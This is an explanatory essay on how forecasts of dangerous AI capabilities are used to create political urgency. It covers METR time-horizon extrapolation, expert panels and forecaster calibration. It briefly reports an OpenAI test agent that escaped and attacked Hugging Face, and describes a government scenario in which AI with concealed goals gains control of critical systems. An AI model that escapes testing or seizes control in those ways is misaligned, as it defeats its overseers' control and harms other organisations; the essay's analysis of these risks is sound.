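# Using forecasts of dangerous AI capabilities to create political urgency: how it works, how well the forecasts are calibrated, and what overstatement costs

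## What capability forecasts are and who commissions them

An AI capability forecast is a prediction of what AI systems will be able to do and when. Campaigners, researchers and governments use such forecasts to argue for rules on AI. In July 2026, more than 125 British lawmakers were backing a campaign for the government to treat "superintelligence", meaning AI that outperforms people at practically everything, as a threat to national and global security. In *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*, Ahmed (2026) wrote in Fortune that artificial general intelligence, AI with the full range of human abilities, "could be as little as three years away". Luciana Berger, the member of the House of Lords who leads the campaign for the advocacy group ControlAI, gave no date, saying "We have no idea when these systems could come into play".

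So the year came from the journalist and the demand for action from the campaigner.

### Dates and probabilities

A dangerous capability is something an AI system can do that could cause severe harm, such as finding and exploiting flaws in software, helping someone make a biological weapon, or automating AI research. A timeline forecast gives the probability that a capability will arrive by each of several dates, for example 10% by the end of 2027 and 36% by the end of 2029. A scenario describes one possible future in detail, with or without a probability attached. In one British government scenario, AI systems with concealed goals have gained significant control over critical systems by 2030. A commissioned forecast is one that a government, an international body or a funder asked for.

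A single timeline forecast contains several years that could pass for "the" year. Take an invented forecaster who, at the start of 2027, spreads the chances for some capability as follows:

| Year | Chance of arrival in that year | Chance of arrival by the end of that year |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% | 10% |
| 2028 | 16% | 26% |
| 2029 | 10% | 36% |
| 2030 | 8% | 44% |
| 2031 | 7% | 51% |
| Later or never | 49% | – |

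The modal year, the single most likely one for arrival, is 2028, with a probability of 16%. The median year, by which the forecaster thinks arrival is as likely as not, is 2031. The two years differ when the probability peaks early and then declines slowly. The forecaster doesn't confidently expect arrival in either year, but when a headline gives only one of them, readers take it as a firm date.

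Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives each of a hundred events a 30% chance, about thirty of them occur. One missed date is therefore weak evidence of bad calibration. A hypothetical forecaster who gives a capability about a 25% chance of arriving by the end of 2028 also gives it about a 75% chance of not arriving by then.

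### Why advocates want urgency

Laws take years to pass. Labour came to power in Britain in 2024 on a manifesto promising "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". By December 2025 the government had not introduced a bill, "because of competing priorities" according to LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025). ControlAI then drafted a bill, which the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced in September 2026 as a private member's bill, without government backing. The law firm Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* explains that such bills very rarely become law because Parliament has so little time for them. MPs often propose them to raise awareness of an issue, according to MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026).

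The table shows why slow lawmaking matters even to someone who doubts the early dates. If Parliament starts work at the beginning of 2027 and needs three years, the law takes effect at the beginning of 2030, and the invented forecaster sees a 36% chance that the capability arrives first. An advocate can accept a median year of 2031 and still think Parliament would be starting late. A bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled in Washington in September 2026 deals with the delay by reversing the usual order. Cappelletti (2026) reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that it would first pause development of the most advanced systems, then have a new federal department write the safety rules. It would also permanently ban superintelligence. The bill is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress.

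Attention is also scarce, and forecasting a near date is one way to move a subject up a crowded agenda. ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti, said in The Epoch Times' *More than 100 UK lawmakers back call for regulations on advanced AI* that "most lawmakers still have not heard about superintelligence and its dangers". Berger complained to Ahmed about how far she had to scroll to find news that an AI agent being tested at OpenAI had escaped and attacked another AI company, Hugging Face.

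The third reason is that some harms cannot be undone. Developers cannot recall an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone may download, once they have released it (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026, *International AI Safety Report 2026*). A society can learn from a reversible harm and legislate afterwards, but it may not get that chance with an irreversible one. *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026) makes this case without naming a year in its summary, and urges governments to act now "instead of waiting for another warning shot".

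Policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that do not work, while those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma." The time available to gather evidence depends on how fast AI capabilities develop, and several governments have asked experts how fast that will be.

### What governments and international bodies received

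The Government Office for Science, which advises British ministers, produced the government's first study to inform the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The study set out five scenarios for 2030, and the office consulted more than 70 experts for these and a companion paper on risks. It chose five "critical uncertainties", factors that were both important and hard to predict: capability, access, safety, use and geopolitics. Two extreme outcomes for each gave 32 combinations. Staff discarded the incoherent ones, which left 13, and experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative.

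The Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024) acknowledges that it was produced quickly and might have missed evidence or perspectives. It also deliberately excludes any largely benign future. Departments were to test policies against the scenarios, so the scenarios had to assume no new government action, and most of the experts thought the risks would go unmanaged without it. That is a sensible design for a stress test, but the five scenarios can't be used to estimate how likely a troubled future is, because the Office chose only troubled ones.

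In June 2026 the Government Office for Science, working with the technology ministry and the AI Security Institute, the state body that tests advanced AI, published *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), a complete rewrite of its earlier edition. It cites figures from the evaluator METR on the length of software tasks that leading models complete about half the time. Measured by how long the tasks take a person, this rose from roughly 4 minutes in March 2024 to roughly 12 hours in February 2026. The new edition has six critical uncertainties because it treats AI's effect on jobs separately from the extent of its use. It also adds a more hopeful scenario, "Augmented Growth", for balance.

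The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies, had published its own set of four trajectories in February 2026. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) addresses the narrower question of how capable the most advanced systems might be by 2030. Its trajectories draw on a review of research, expert interviews, foresight methods and trend extrapolation. The two studies agree fairly well.

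| Progress to 2030 | Hobbs and colleagues | Government Office for Science |
|---|---|---|
| Stalls | AI does tasks that take people hours, but unreliably and with much support | No equivalent |
| Slows | AI is a useful assistant for well-scoped tasks of hours or days | "Slow Burn" and "Open Frontier": AI outperforms people at a minority of cognitive tasks |
| Continues | AI does many professional digital tasks that take people a month | "Augmented Growth" and "Transformation Economy": AI matches most people at most cognitive tasks |
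| Accelerates | AI matches or surpasses people in cognitive tasks | "Take-Off": AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |

Both bodies say their scenarios are "not predictions". In the OECD paper, Hobbs and colleagues assign no probabilities, and they found too little evidence to discount any of the four paths. The experts they consulted had little confidence that they could predict the pace of progress. The British study treats likelihoods as outside its scope. The two studies differ on whether progress could stall. The OECD paper, which uses information up to October 2025, allows for a plateau at about that level. By June 2026 the British officials assumed that even their lowest capability score meant systems substantially better than those already in use.

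The British study still mentions specific years. The summaries of "Transformation Economy" and "Take-Off" both open with the words "From 2029 onwards", and a hurried reader could mistake 2029 for the government's predicted date for AI that outperforms human experts. Even in the two slow scenarios, AI systems outperform experts in cybersecurity by 2030, so a minister worried about AI-assisted hacking has little reason to wait and see which scenario occurs.

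The *International AI Safety Report 2026* has the broadest mandate of these studies. World leaders at the Bletchley summit asked for a shared evidence base on general-purpose AI. More than 100 experts contributed to this second edition, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and advised by nominees of over 30 countries and international organisations. The report makes no policy recommendations. Its chapter on capabilities by 2030 uses the OECD's four trajectories and adds forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that collects probability estimates from experts.

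That chapter does give conditional dates. If the trend of recent years holds, AI systems could complete software tasks of several hours by 2027 and of several days by 2030, succeeding 80% of the time. The Institute's experts gave even odds that AI would reach 75% accuracy by 2030 on undergraduate-level problems from a hard mathematics test. These dates are for programming and mathematics, and forecasting a dangerous capability from them takes a further argument. Bengio and colleagues write that researchers cannot reliably predict when specific capabilities will emerge. Models also improved faster than the chapter could be updated. Bengio and colleagues put the longest software task that models could complete half the time in 2025 at 2.5 hours, but by the month of publication METR's figure was 12 hours. At the seven-month doubling time they quote, such a rise takes about sixteen months.

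The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, presents measurements from two years of tests on more than 30 systems. By then, models completed apprentice-level cybersecurity tasks half the time on average, up from just over 10% in early 2024. In 2025 the Institute tested the first model able to complete tasks that typically require ten years' experience. It also tracked the time horizon for cyber work, which is the length of task a model can complete at a set success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would need. At a 50% success rate, the horizon rose from under ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour in mid-2025, doubling roughly every eight months. In biology, people without scientific training who used leading models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet.

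The Institute states that its report "should not be read as a forecast". It comes closest to forecasting when it says the trend may plausibly lead to artificial general intelligence "in the coming years".

### Who supplies the dates, and what each author stands to gain

Official studies mostly avoid dating dangerous capabilities, and the best-known dates come from people with no official role. Daniel Kokotajlo, whose nonprofit AI Futures Project is known for the scenario *AI 2027*, told a US Senate subcommittee in September 2026 that the chance of companies automating AI research was "about 50%" by the end of 2028, which makes 2028 his median year in the terms above (Kokotajlo, 2026, in *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*). Two months later, the trade publication Defense One ran a headline that superintelligence might arrive "as soon as next year", citing unnamed experts (Croxton, 2026, in *‘I was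 seriously wrong’*).

Officials have good reasons for leaving the year out. Government scientists want departments to keep using their scenarios, and a failed prediction would make that harder. An international panel has to keep the support of experts and governments with different views. The OECD paper carries a notice that it does not represent the official views of the organisation or its members. The AI Security Institute has a more specific interest. Its testing depends on voluntary agreements with AI companies, as Lord Tarassenko observed in a House of Lords debate in January 2026, so it needs their cooperation. It also benefits when the public sees that its tests matter. In the Institute's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025), the government's stated aims include building trust and highlighting the Institute's "world‑leading technical work".

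Nonprofits can publish what they believe without approval from thirty governments. Forecasting a near and vivid date can bring them attention, and probably donors. A research group that forecasts for a living also stakes its reputation on being right, while a campaign group is judged on its political results. ControlAI describes its work in Westminster as raising awareness through advice on legislation, amendments and debates. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, says the group began with no parliamentary contacts and had about three people working on British parliamentary advocacy. The post counts signatures, debates and amendments as results, but not accuracy about dates. Berger's "no idea" suggests, though, that the campaign does not need a date to recruit supporters.

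AI companies know the most about what is coming because they see their own models first, and they have commercial reasons to keep much of it to themselves. They have also announced data-centre investments of more than $100 billion in expectation of better systems, and forecasts that powerful AI is close help justify the spending. But salesmanship doesn't fully explain their warnings. Cappelletti describes the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI as at odds with President Trump, who has resisted calls for more government oversight, and several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the Sanders bill, which would halt their employers' most advanced work.

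In practice, political arguments mix these kinds of source. Lord Hunt of Kings Heath opened that January debate by thanking ControlAI for its support (Hansard, the record of Parliament, 2026). He quoted Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, on the "almost unimaginable power" that humanity is "about to be handed", and then the AI Security Institute on a possible "irreversible loss of control over advanced AI systems". He used both quotations to argue for an international moratorium. The Institute's sentence describes a worst case and gives no date, and the suggestion that the danger was near came from Amodei. Tarassenko answered that experts disagree widely about how close superintelligence is and that nobody could enforce a moratorium. He preferred a commission on the ethics of the technology and a consultation on regulating general AI systems.

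Readers can also work out a year that officials did not publish. If the length of the Institute's cyber task doubles every eight months from one hour in mid-2025, it reaches eight hours, a full working day, in mid-2027.

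## How a trend or an expert panel becomes a single year

Trend extrapolation needs only a recent measurement and a doubling time to produce an estimate such as mid-2027 for day-long cyber tasks. The main alternative is to ask a panel of people for their probabilities. Both methods give a range of possible dates, which headlines reduce to one.

### Extending a trend

Most extrapolations of AI progress start from METR's time horizons. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced the measure, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the current procedure. METR times professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity on a set of tasks, and takes the average time of the successful attempts at each task as its length. It then runs an AI model six times on each task and fits a curve showing how the model's chance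 of success falls as tasks get longer. The model's 80% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 80%. Its 50% horizon is longer because the standard is lower.

A forecaster turns a horizon into a date with this formula:

arrival date = today + doubling time × log₂(target horizon ÷ current horizon)

The logarithm is the number of doublings remaining. On 20 April 2026 the longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours. A target of 8 hours is 5.3 times as long, or 2.4 doublings away. If each doubling takes four months, the horizon reaches 8 hours in just under ten months, in February 2027. If each takes seven months, it gets there in September 2027.

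On 8 May METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes. Starting the same calculation from this model gives much earlier dates.

| Starting point | Doublings to 8 hours | Date at 4 months per doubling | Date at 7 months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 hours, 20 April 2026 | 2.4 | February 2027 | September 2027 |
| 3 hours 6 minutes, 8 May 2026 | 1.4 | October 2026 | February 2027 |

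A single model, measured eighteen days later, moved the forecast date earlier by nearly four months at the fast growth rate and nearly seven at the slow one. The formula assumes smooth growth, but horizons jump when companies release models, so the date depends partly on whether the forecaster calculated it just before or just after a release.

The forecast year also depends on the doubling time of AI time horizons, which has been getting shorter. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put it at about 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025. After METR revised its tasks in January 2026, the forum post *METR Time Horizons* estimated that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, or doubling every 3.6 months, compared with threefold a year before 2024. The post also predicted that growth would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027.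 Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, gives a doubling time of four months. METR justifies using an exponential curve by saying that it fits the models of 2019 to early 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola does. Forecasters who use an exponential curve must still choose which period's growth rate to extend.

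In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), a forecaster who now works at METR, explains how she adjusted a trend to make a forecast. In January 2026 the best model had a 50% horizon of about five hours, and the long-run trend pointed to somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra published a higher median of 24 hours because recent growth might have been faster than the trend. She gave a one-in-five chance of less than about 15 hours and a one-in-five chance of more than about 40. Most careful extrapolations also combine a trend with a personal adjustment.

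The starting point is uncertain too. METR's February 2026 estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 had a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that interval is 3.6 doublings above the bottom, so uncertainty about what an existing model can do spreads the arrival date over nearly fifteen months at the fast rate and just over two years at the slow one. According to Cotra, the interval is wide because the test set has few very long tasks and METR often had to guess how long people would need for them.

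Analysts correcting for these errors disagree about the direction. In a March note, METR (2026) suggested that allowing for noise in the human times might lower the leading models' 50% horizons by about 30%, though the reduction could be anywhere from zero to 60%. Leaving out the publicly available tasks cut Opus 4.6's horizon by 40%. The blogger ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that counting the people who tried a task and failed raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, equivalent to about five months of growth at the fast rate. But the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Outsiders can therefore trust the pace of growth more than the level, although the doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to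 more skilled people, which ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check.

The formula also treats every doubling as equally hard. Fithian (2026) tested this in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, using 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were barely harder for the AI systems than tasks that take 2 minutes, but outside that range difficulty rose fairly steadily with task length. Moving from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A forecaster who measures the doubling time while models are progressing through the 2-to-30-minute range will expect later doublings too soon.

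### What the latest measurements cover

METR (2026) acknowledged in January that even its enlarged test set had relatively few tasks too hard for the newest models, and in May it warned that readings above 16 hours were unreliable. In August, Mythos Preview was still the most recent model on METR's page. The next update came on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". It included much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America, some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but models remained weaker at work that needs judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful.

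The technology writer Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, suggests how wide that gap may be. Naam inferred METR-style horizons from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, and estimated a horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% success on 1 September 2026. On that estimate, AI had already passed the eight-hour mark, sooner than any date in the table above. Naam then compared the estimate with data from OpenAI and Google on their internal research work. The ratios Naam reports imply an 80% horizon of roughly 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google. Naam addresses the objection that some real assignments may be impossible for anyone, which would lower the success rate however good the model. Even so, a gap of more than a hundredfold is too large to leave out of a political argument that rests on the chart.

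METR cautions against reading an eight-hour horizon as the ability to do anyone's job for a day. Its tasks are mostly technical and well specified, and need little background knowledge, so the right comparison is a new hire or a freelancer. How well the trend predicts a dangerous capability depends on how closely that capability resembles METR's tasks. A program that exploits a software flaw either works or fails, much like those tasks, so the trend is a fair guide to that kind of hacking. Automating AI research also requires choosing which questions to pursue, so the trend probably gives too early a date for it.

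### Asking a panel

The Forecasting Research Institute has run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP, since June 2025, and plans to continue until 2028. It surveys more than 300 experts, including computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and AI company staff. It also surveys 60 superforecasters, generalists with a proven record in forecasting tournaments, and about 1,400 members of the American public. Panellists give numerical forecasts and explain their reasoning. Because the same people answer in successive waves, the organisers can see when they change their minds and, eventually, who was right.

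In the eighth wave, from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the panel forecast whether and when artificial general intelligence would arrive. To qualify, a commercially available system had to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Panellists first gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that such a system existed. They then gave the year they expected this, assuming it happened.

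According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance of agreement before 2100. Conditional on that agreement, the median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a median year of 2047.

The median year is 2050 only under this condition. Multiplying each probability by 80% to remove the condition gives about a 20% chance by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, which puts the median in the late 2050s. This calculation is rough because the median answers to the two questions may not come from the same people. The heading above these results omits the condition and refers to "a median forecast that it will occur by 2050". A footnote in the same post defines the milestone differently, using "top human performance" instead of the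 90th percentile.

The panel also forecast METR's benchmark. The median expert gave even odds that a model would reach an 80% horizon of eight hours by 2030. The median superforecaster gave 2028 and the median member of the public gave 2037. All three dates are later than those extrapolated with the formula.

The experts' near and far forecasts also imply very different growth rates. Their median forecast for the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours, which Mythos Preview nearly reached before the survey closed. Growth from 1.5 hours in April to 3.4 hours in December means a doubling about every seven months, which would bring the horizon to eight hours in September 2027. For the horizon to reach eight hours only in 2030, as they forecast, each doubling after 2026 would have to take more than two years. Perhaps the experts expected a sharp slowdown, or they may have used the trend for the near question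 and general caution for the far one.

The experts behind a panel's median differ a great deal. In LEAP's first waves, the top quarter of experts expected AI-discovered drugs to make up at least half the sales of newly approved American drugs in 2040, while the bottom quarter expected a tenth or less. An advocate who quotes only the panel's median year leaves out each expert's own uncertainty and the disagreement among experts.

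### From a range to one year

A wait cannot be shorter than zero but can be very long, so forecasts of arrival times usually have a long tail on the late side. Forecasters often describe this with a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the wait follows a bell curve. This suits the extrapolation formula because if the estimated doubling time could be wrong by a factor of two, the total wait could be wrong by the same factor.

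Suppose a forecaster at the start of 2027 gives a capability a median wait of four years and a spread of 0.8, where the spread, σ, is the standard deviation of the logarithm. That means a roughly two-in-three chance that the wait will be between 1.8 and 8.9 years. Two formulas give the most likely moment of arrival, called the mode, and the chance that the capability has arrived by then:

mode = median × e^(−σ²) = 4 × e^(−0.64) = 2.1 years

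chance of arrival by the mode = Φ(−σ) = Φ(−0.8) = 21%

Here Φ is the share of a standard bell curve lying below a given point. The mode falls in early 2029, but there is a 79% chance that the capability won't have arrived by then. The most likely calendar year is 2029, though the chance of arrival in that year is only 17%. The median is the start of 2031.

A change in the spread moves the mode a long way even when the median stays at four years.

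| Spread | Mode | Chance of arrival by the mode | Middle half of the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 3.4 years | 34% | 3.1 to 5.2 years |
| 0.8 | 2.1 years | 21% | 2.3 to 6.9 years |
| 1.2 | 0.9 years | 12% | 1.8 to 9.0 years |

When two forecasters agree on the median year, the more uncertain one will have an earlier, and so more alarming, modal (most likely) year. The scenario *AI 2027* took its title from a modal year, but many readers understood it as a firm date.

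Quoting the median is safer, but it leaves out the early part of the forecast, which may matter most to a government. In the example with a spread of 0.8, the capability has a one-in-ten chance of arriving within 1.4 years. A minister deciding how soon to have emergency powers ready would learn more from that number than from the four-year median.

### Dropped conditions and swapped definitions

Reducing a forecast to a single year discards the probabilities around it. The forecast can also lose its assumptions or the definition of what it forecasts, and both were missing from the title of a November 2026 post. The title of *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) continues "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". An intelligence explosion is a runaway acceleration in which AI systems build better AI systems. The text forecasts that a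 "Superhuman AI Researcher" would "likely" arrive in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". It defines that milestone roughly as the point at which a company would rather have automated researchers alone than the world's best human researchers without any AI. Such a system could set off an intelligence explosion, but it might not.

The assumption that AI development won't slow down matters especially in politics, because campaigners cite these forecasts to bring about a slowdown. If a government halted development in early 2027, the forecast would no longer apply, and the absence of superhuman AI researchers at the end of the year would be weak evidence that the forecasters had been wrong. An advocate who leaves out the assumption and then succeeds in getting a slowdown may appear to have raised a false alarm.

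The probability in a forecast can also depend on a condition attached to it. In a pilot survey with the Forecasting Research Institute, METR asked 8 AI forecasting experts and 10 superforecasters how likely it was that AI progress would accelerate threefold before 2029. The median superforecaster said 8%, but 18% if AI systems had outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month. The experts' estimate rose only from 20% to 20.5% under the same condition. The figures are only suggestive because there were so few participants, but quoting the 18% without its condition would make the superforecasters' estimate look more than twice as high as it was.

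Caveats about what a milestone means also tend to disappear when someone writes the summary. In February 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's blog reported that the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the human baseline on ForecastBench, a test of forecasting accuracy, by 2028. It called superforecasters "the most bullish group". Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) points out that the full report also described disagreement about what this would mean. Some superforecasters expected an early win because the test has many data-heavy questions and AI systems get repeated attempts at it. Good Judgment sells the work of human superforecasters and has an interest in making this point, but its comparison of the two texts is sound.

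News reports make larger substitutions. In February 2026, Coast FM, a local British radio station, reported in *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* that AI was "getting twice as good" roughly every seven months. The doubling was in the time horizon on software tasks, and no scale exists for measuring whether AI in general is twice as good.

Readers can make the same mistake with the names of the milestones. An automated coder can take over an AI company's programming. Artificial general intelligence, in LEAP's sense, outperforms strong professionals in every kind of desk work, and superintelligence is more capable still. Forecasters generally expect them in that order, so a campaigner can make superintelligence seem closer by giving it the coder's date, and a sceptic can make automated hacking seem remote by quoting the panel's date of 2050. Definitions explain only part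 of the gap between 2027 and 2050. Lifland and colleagues also expect one advance to lead quickly to the next, while the median LEAP expert evidently does not.

### How shares of a panel became probabilities

The Forecasting Research Institute made a subtler error in November 2025, when it published LEAP's first results. One question described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes prize-worthy novels and outcompetes any human software engineer. Respondents estimated what percentage of LEAP panellists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for reality. The average answer for the rapid scenario was 23%. The Institute's summary reported this predicted share of panellists as a probability, stating that the average expert saw "a 23% chance" of that scenario.

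A critic writing online identified two problems. The first was that panellists had to pick one of three descriptions and could not reject them all. Even the description of slow progress included AI completing about half of the freelance software jobs that take a person eight hours. A vote for a description therefore meant only that the panellist thought it was the closest of the three, and the summary left that out.

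The second and more serious problem, which the critic raised on 20 November, was that the answers were predicted shares of a vote rather than probabilities. A candidate predicted to win 55% of the vote could have a 90% chance of winning. Someone who is 51% sure that 30% of panellists will choose a scenario gives the same answer, 30%, as someone who is 99% sure.

Converting an expected share of votes into a probability requires assumptions about how the panel would vote. If nine in ten panellists would choose "rapid" after rapid progress, and one in ten would choose it otherwise, an expected share of 23% corresponds to a 16% probability of rapid progress. If only six in ten would recognise rapid progress and nobody would report it mistakenly, the same 23% corresponds to a probability of 38%. The expected share is sure to equal the probability only if the whole panel would agree about what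 had happened.

One of the survey's authors accepted the first criticism at once but defended the use of probabilities. The author explained that the question's format relies on the judgement of a crowd to settle matters that have no objective answer, and lets the organisers reward accuracy. The pseudonymous blogger titotal agreed with the critic about the second problem and persuaded the Institute that it was an error. By 2 December the Institute had changed both the report and its online summary to state that the average expert thought 23% of panellists would say the world most closely matched the rapid scenario. titotal published a full explanation a few days later.

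The 2026 AGI question also depends on what panellists will agree about, but it is worded as the probability that more than half of them will agree. Its 80% is therefore a real probability, though it is about a majority's opinion.

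## How accurate dated forecasts of AI capabilities have been

Once the date in a forecast has passed, anyone can compare the stated probability with what happened. The usual measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecast scores 0 and a completely confident wrong one scores 1. Answering 50% to every question scores 0.25, so a forecaster who averages above 0.25 would have done better to do that.

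In 2022 a group of superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school pupils, by 2025. Domain experts gave 8.6%. AI systems reached that level in July 2025. The organisers had asked for the year of the first gold medal, but treated as a yes-or-no question about 2025, the forecasts score as follows:

superforecasters: (0.023 − 1)² ≈ 0.95

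domain experts: (0.086 − 1)² ≈ 0.84

coin flip: (0.5 − 1)² = 0.25

If AI had fallen short, the superforecasters would have scored about 0.0005 and the coin flip still 0.25. A confident forecast scores well if it is right and very badly if it is wrong. A forecaster who believes the chance is p and states q expects a score of p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which is lowest, and therefore best, when q equals p, so exaggerating never improves the expected score. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, describe this incentive to be truthful as a feature of the scoring rules they chose for LEAP.

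One very bad score does not prove bad calibration, since events with a true chance of 2.3% still happen about once in 43 tries. It takes roughly 90 resolved forecasts to tell whether a forecaster's "70%" events happen 70% or 60% of the time. Each of the studies below has fewer resolved AI questions than that, so it matters a lot whether the misses are in the same direction.

### The 2022 tournament

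The Olympiad forecasts come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which brought together 169 superforecasters and domain experts between June and October 2022, shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute, which organised the tournament, scored the forecasts in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Four of those 38 questions covered AI performance on the Olympiad and on three benchmarks, MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). The table gives the probability that each group assigned to what happened.

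| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts and the superforecasters both forecast too low on all four questions, and the superforecasters' forecasts were lower each time. The same rapid improvement in large language models lay behind all four errors, so they were not independent. A forecaster who failed to anticipate that improvement was bound to be wrong on several questions.

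The participants underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in green technology, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, when the median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million. The experts expected more progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made them more accurate on AI and less accurate on green technology. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

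An advocate who quotes the AI results as proof that specialists see further should therefore be ready for the hydrogen figures.

Participants did much better than a sample of educated members of the public, whose typical score would have ranked around the 3rd percentile among participants. But individual participants did not beat two mechanical rules, one that assumes nothing changes and one that extends the current trend. The median of all participants' forecasts was considerably more accurate, and there was weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat trend extrapolation. The Institute points out that the questions favored these rules, because many concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not occur. Even so, a government that pays for a panel should also have someone extend the trend line, because doing so costs almost nothing.

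To learn whose views on long-run danger deserved more trust, the organisers compared each participant's accuracy on the 38 questions with that person's estimates of catastrophic risk by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, so neither campaigners nor sceptics can cite these results as evidence that people who share their view forecast more accurately. More questions come due in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

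### The virology test

In a later study of a dangerous capability, researchers at the same Institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters about how language models might change the risk of a human-caused epidemic. They asked for the probability that such an epidemic, defined as one that kills more than 100,000 people, would happen in 2028.

They also asked when AI would reach various levels of skill, such as matching a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which measures how well people or models can troubleshoot laboratory experiments. Most participants thought this would happen only after 2030. The researchers then worked with the biosecurity group SecureBio to test human experts and compare them with existing models. OpenAI's o3 had matched the top team by April 2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting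 biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. AI had probably also reached another of the skill levels, on a test of long-form answers about biological threats.

This was a miss of more than five years on a question about the near future, by people who knew the subject. It also had a practical consequence, because the participants had said that the threshold mattered. The experts' median estimates for 2028 were:

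| Situation | Chance of such an epidemic in 2028 |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.3% |
| AI matches the top virology team | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to synthesise influenza | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI models and mandatory screening of DNA orders | 0.4% |

The experts' 0.4% figure in the last row applies to the influenza scenario, where the risk starts at 1.25%. It assumes both that AI companies prevent users from getting round their models' restrictions and that the law requires sellers of synthetic genetic material to screen customers and orders. The experts never compared it with the 1.5% in the second row, so campaigners can't cite them as saying that safeguards would cut the risk from 1.5% to 0.4%. Within the influenza scenario, the two measures together remove nearly all the added risk, which is more useful for a legislator to know than any date.

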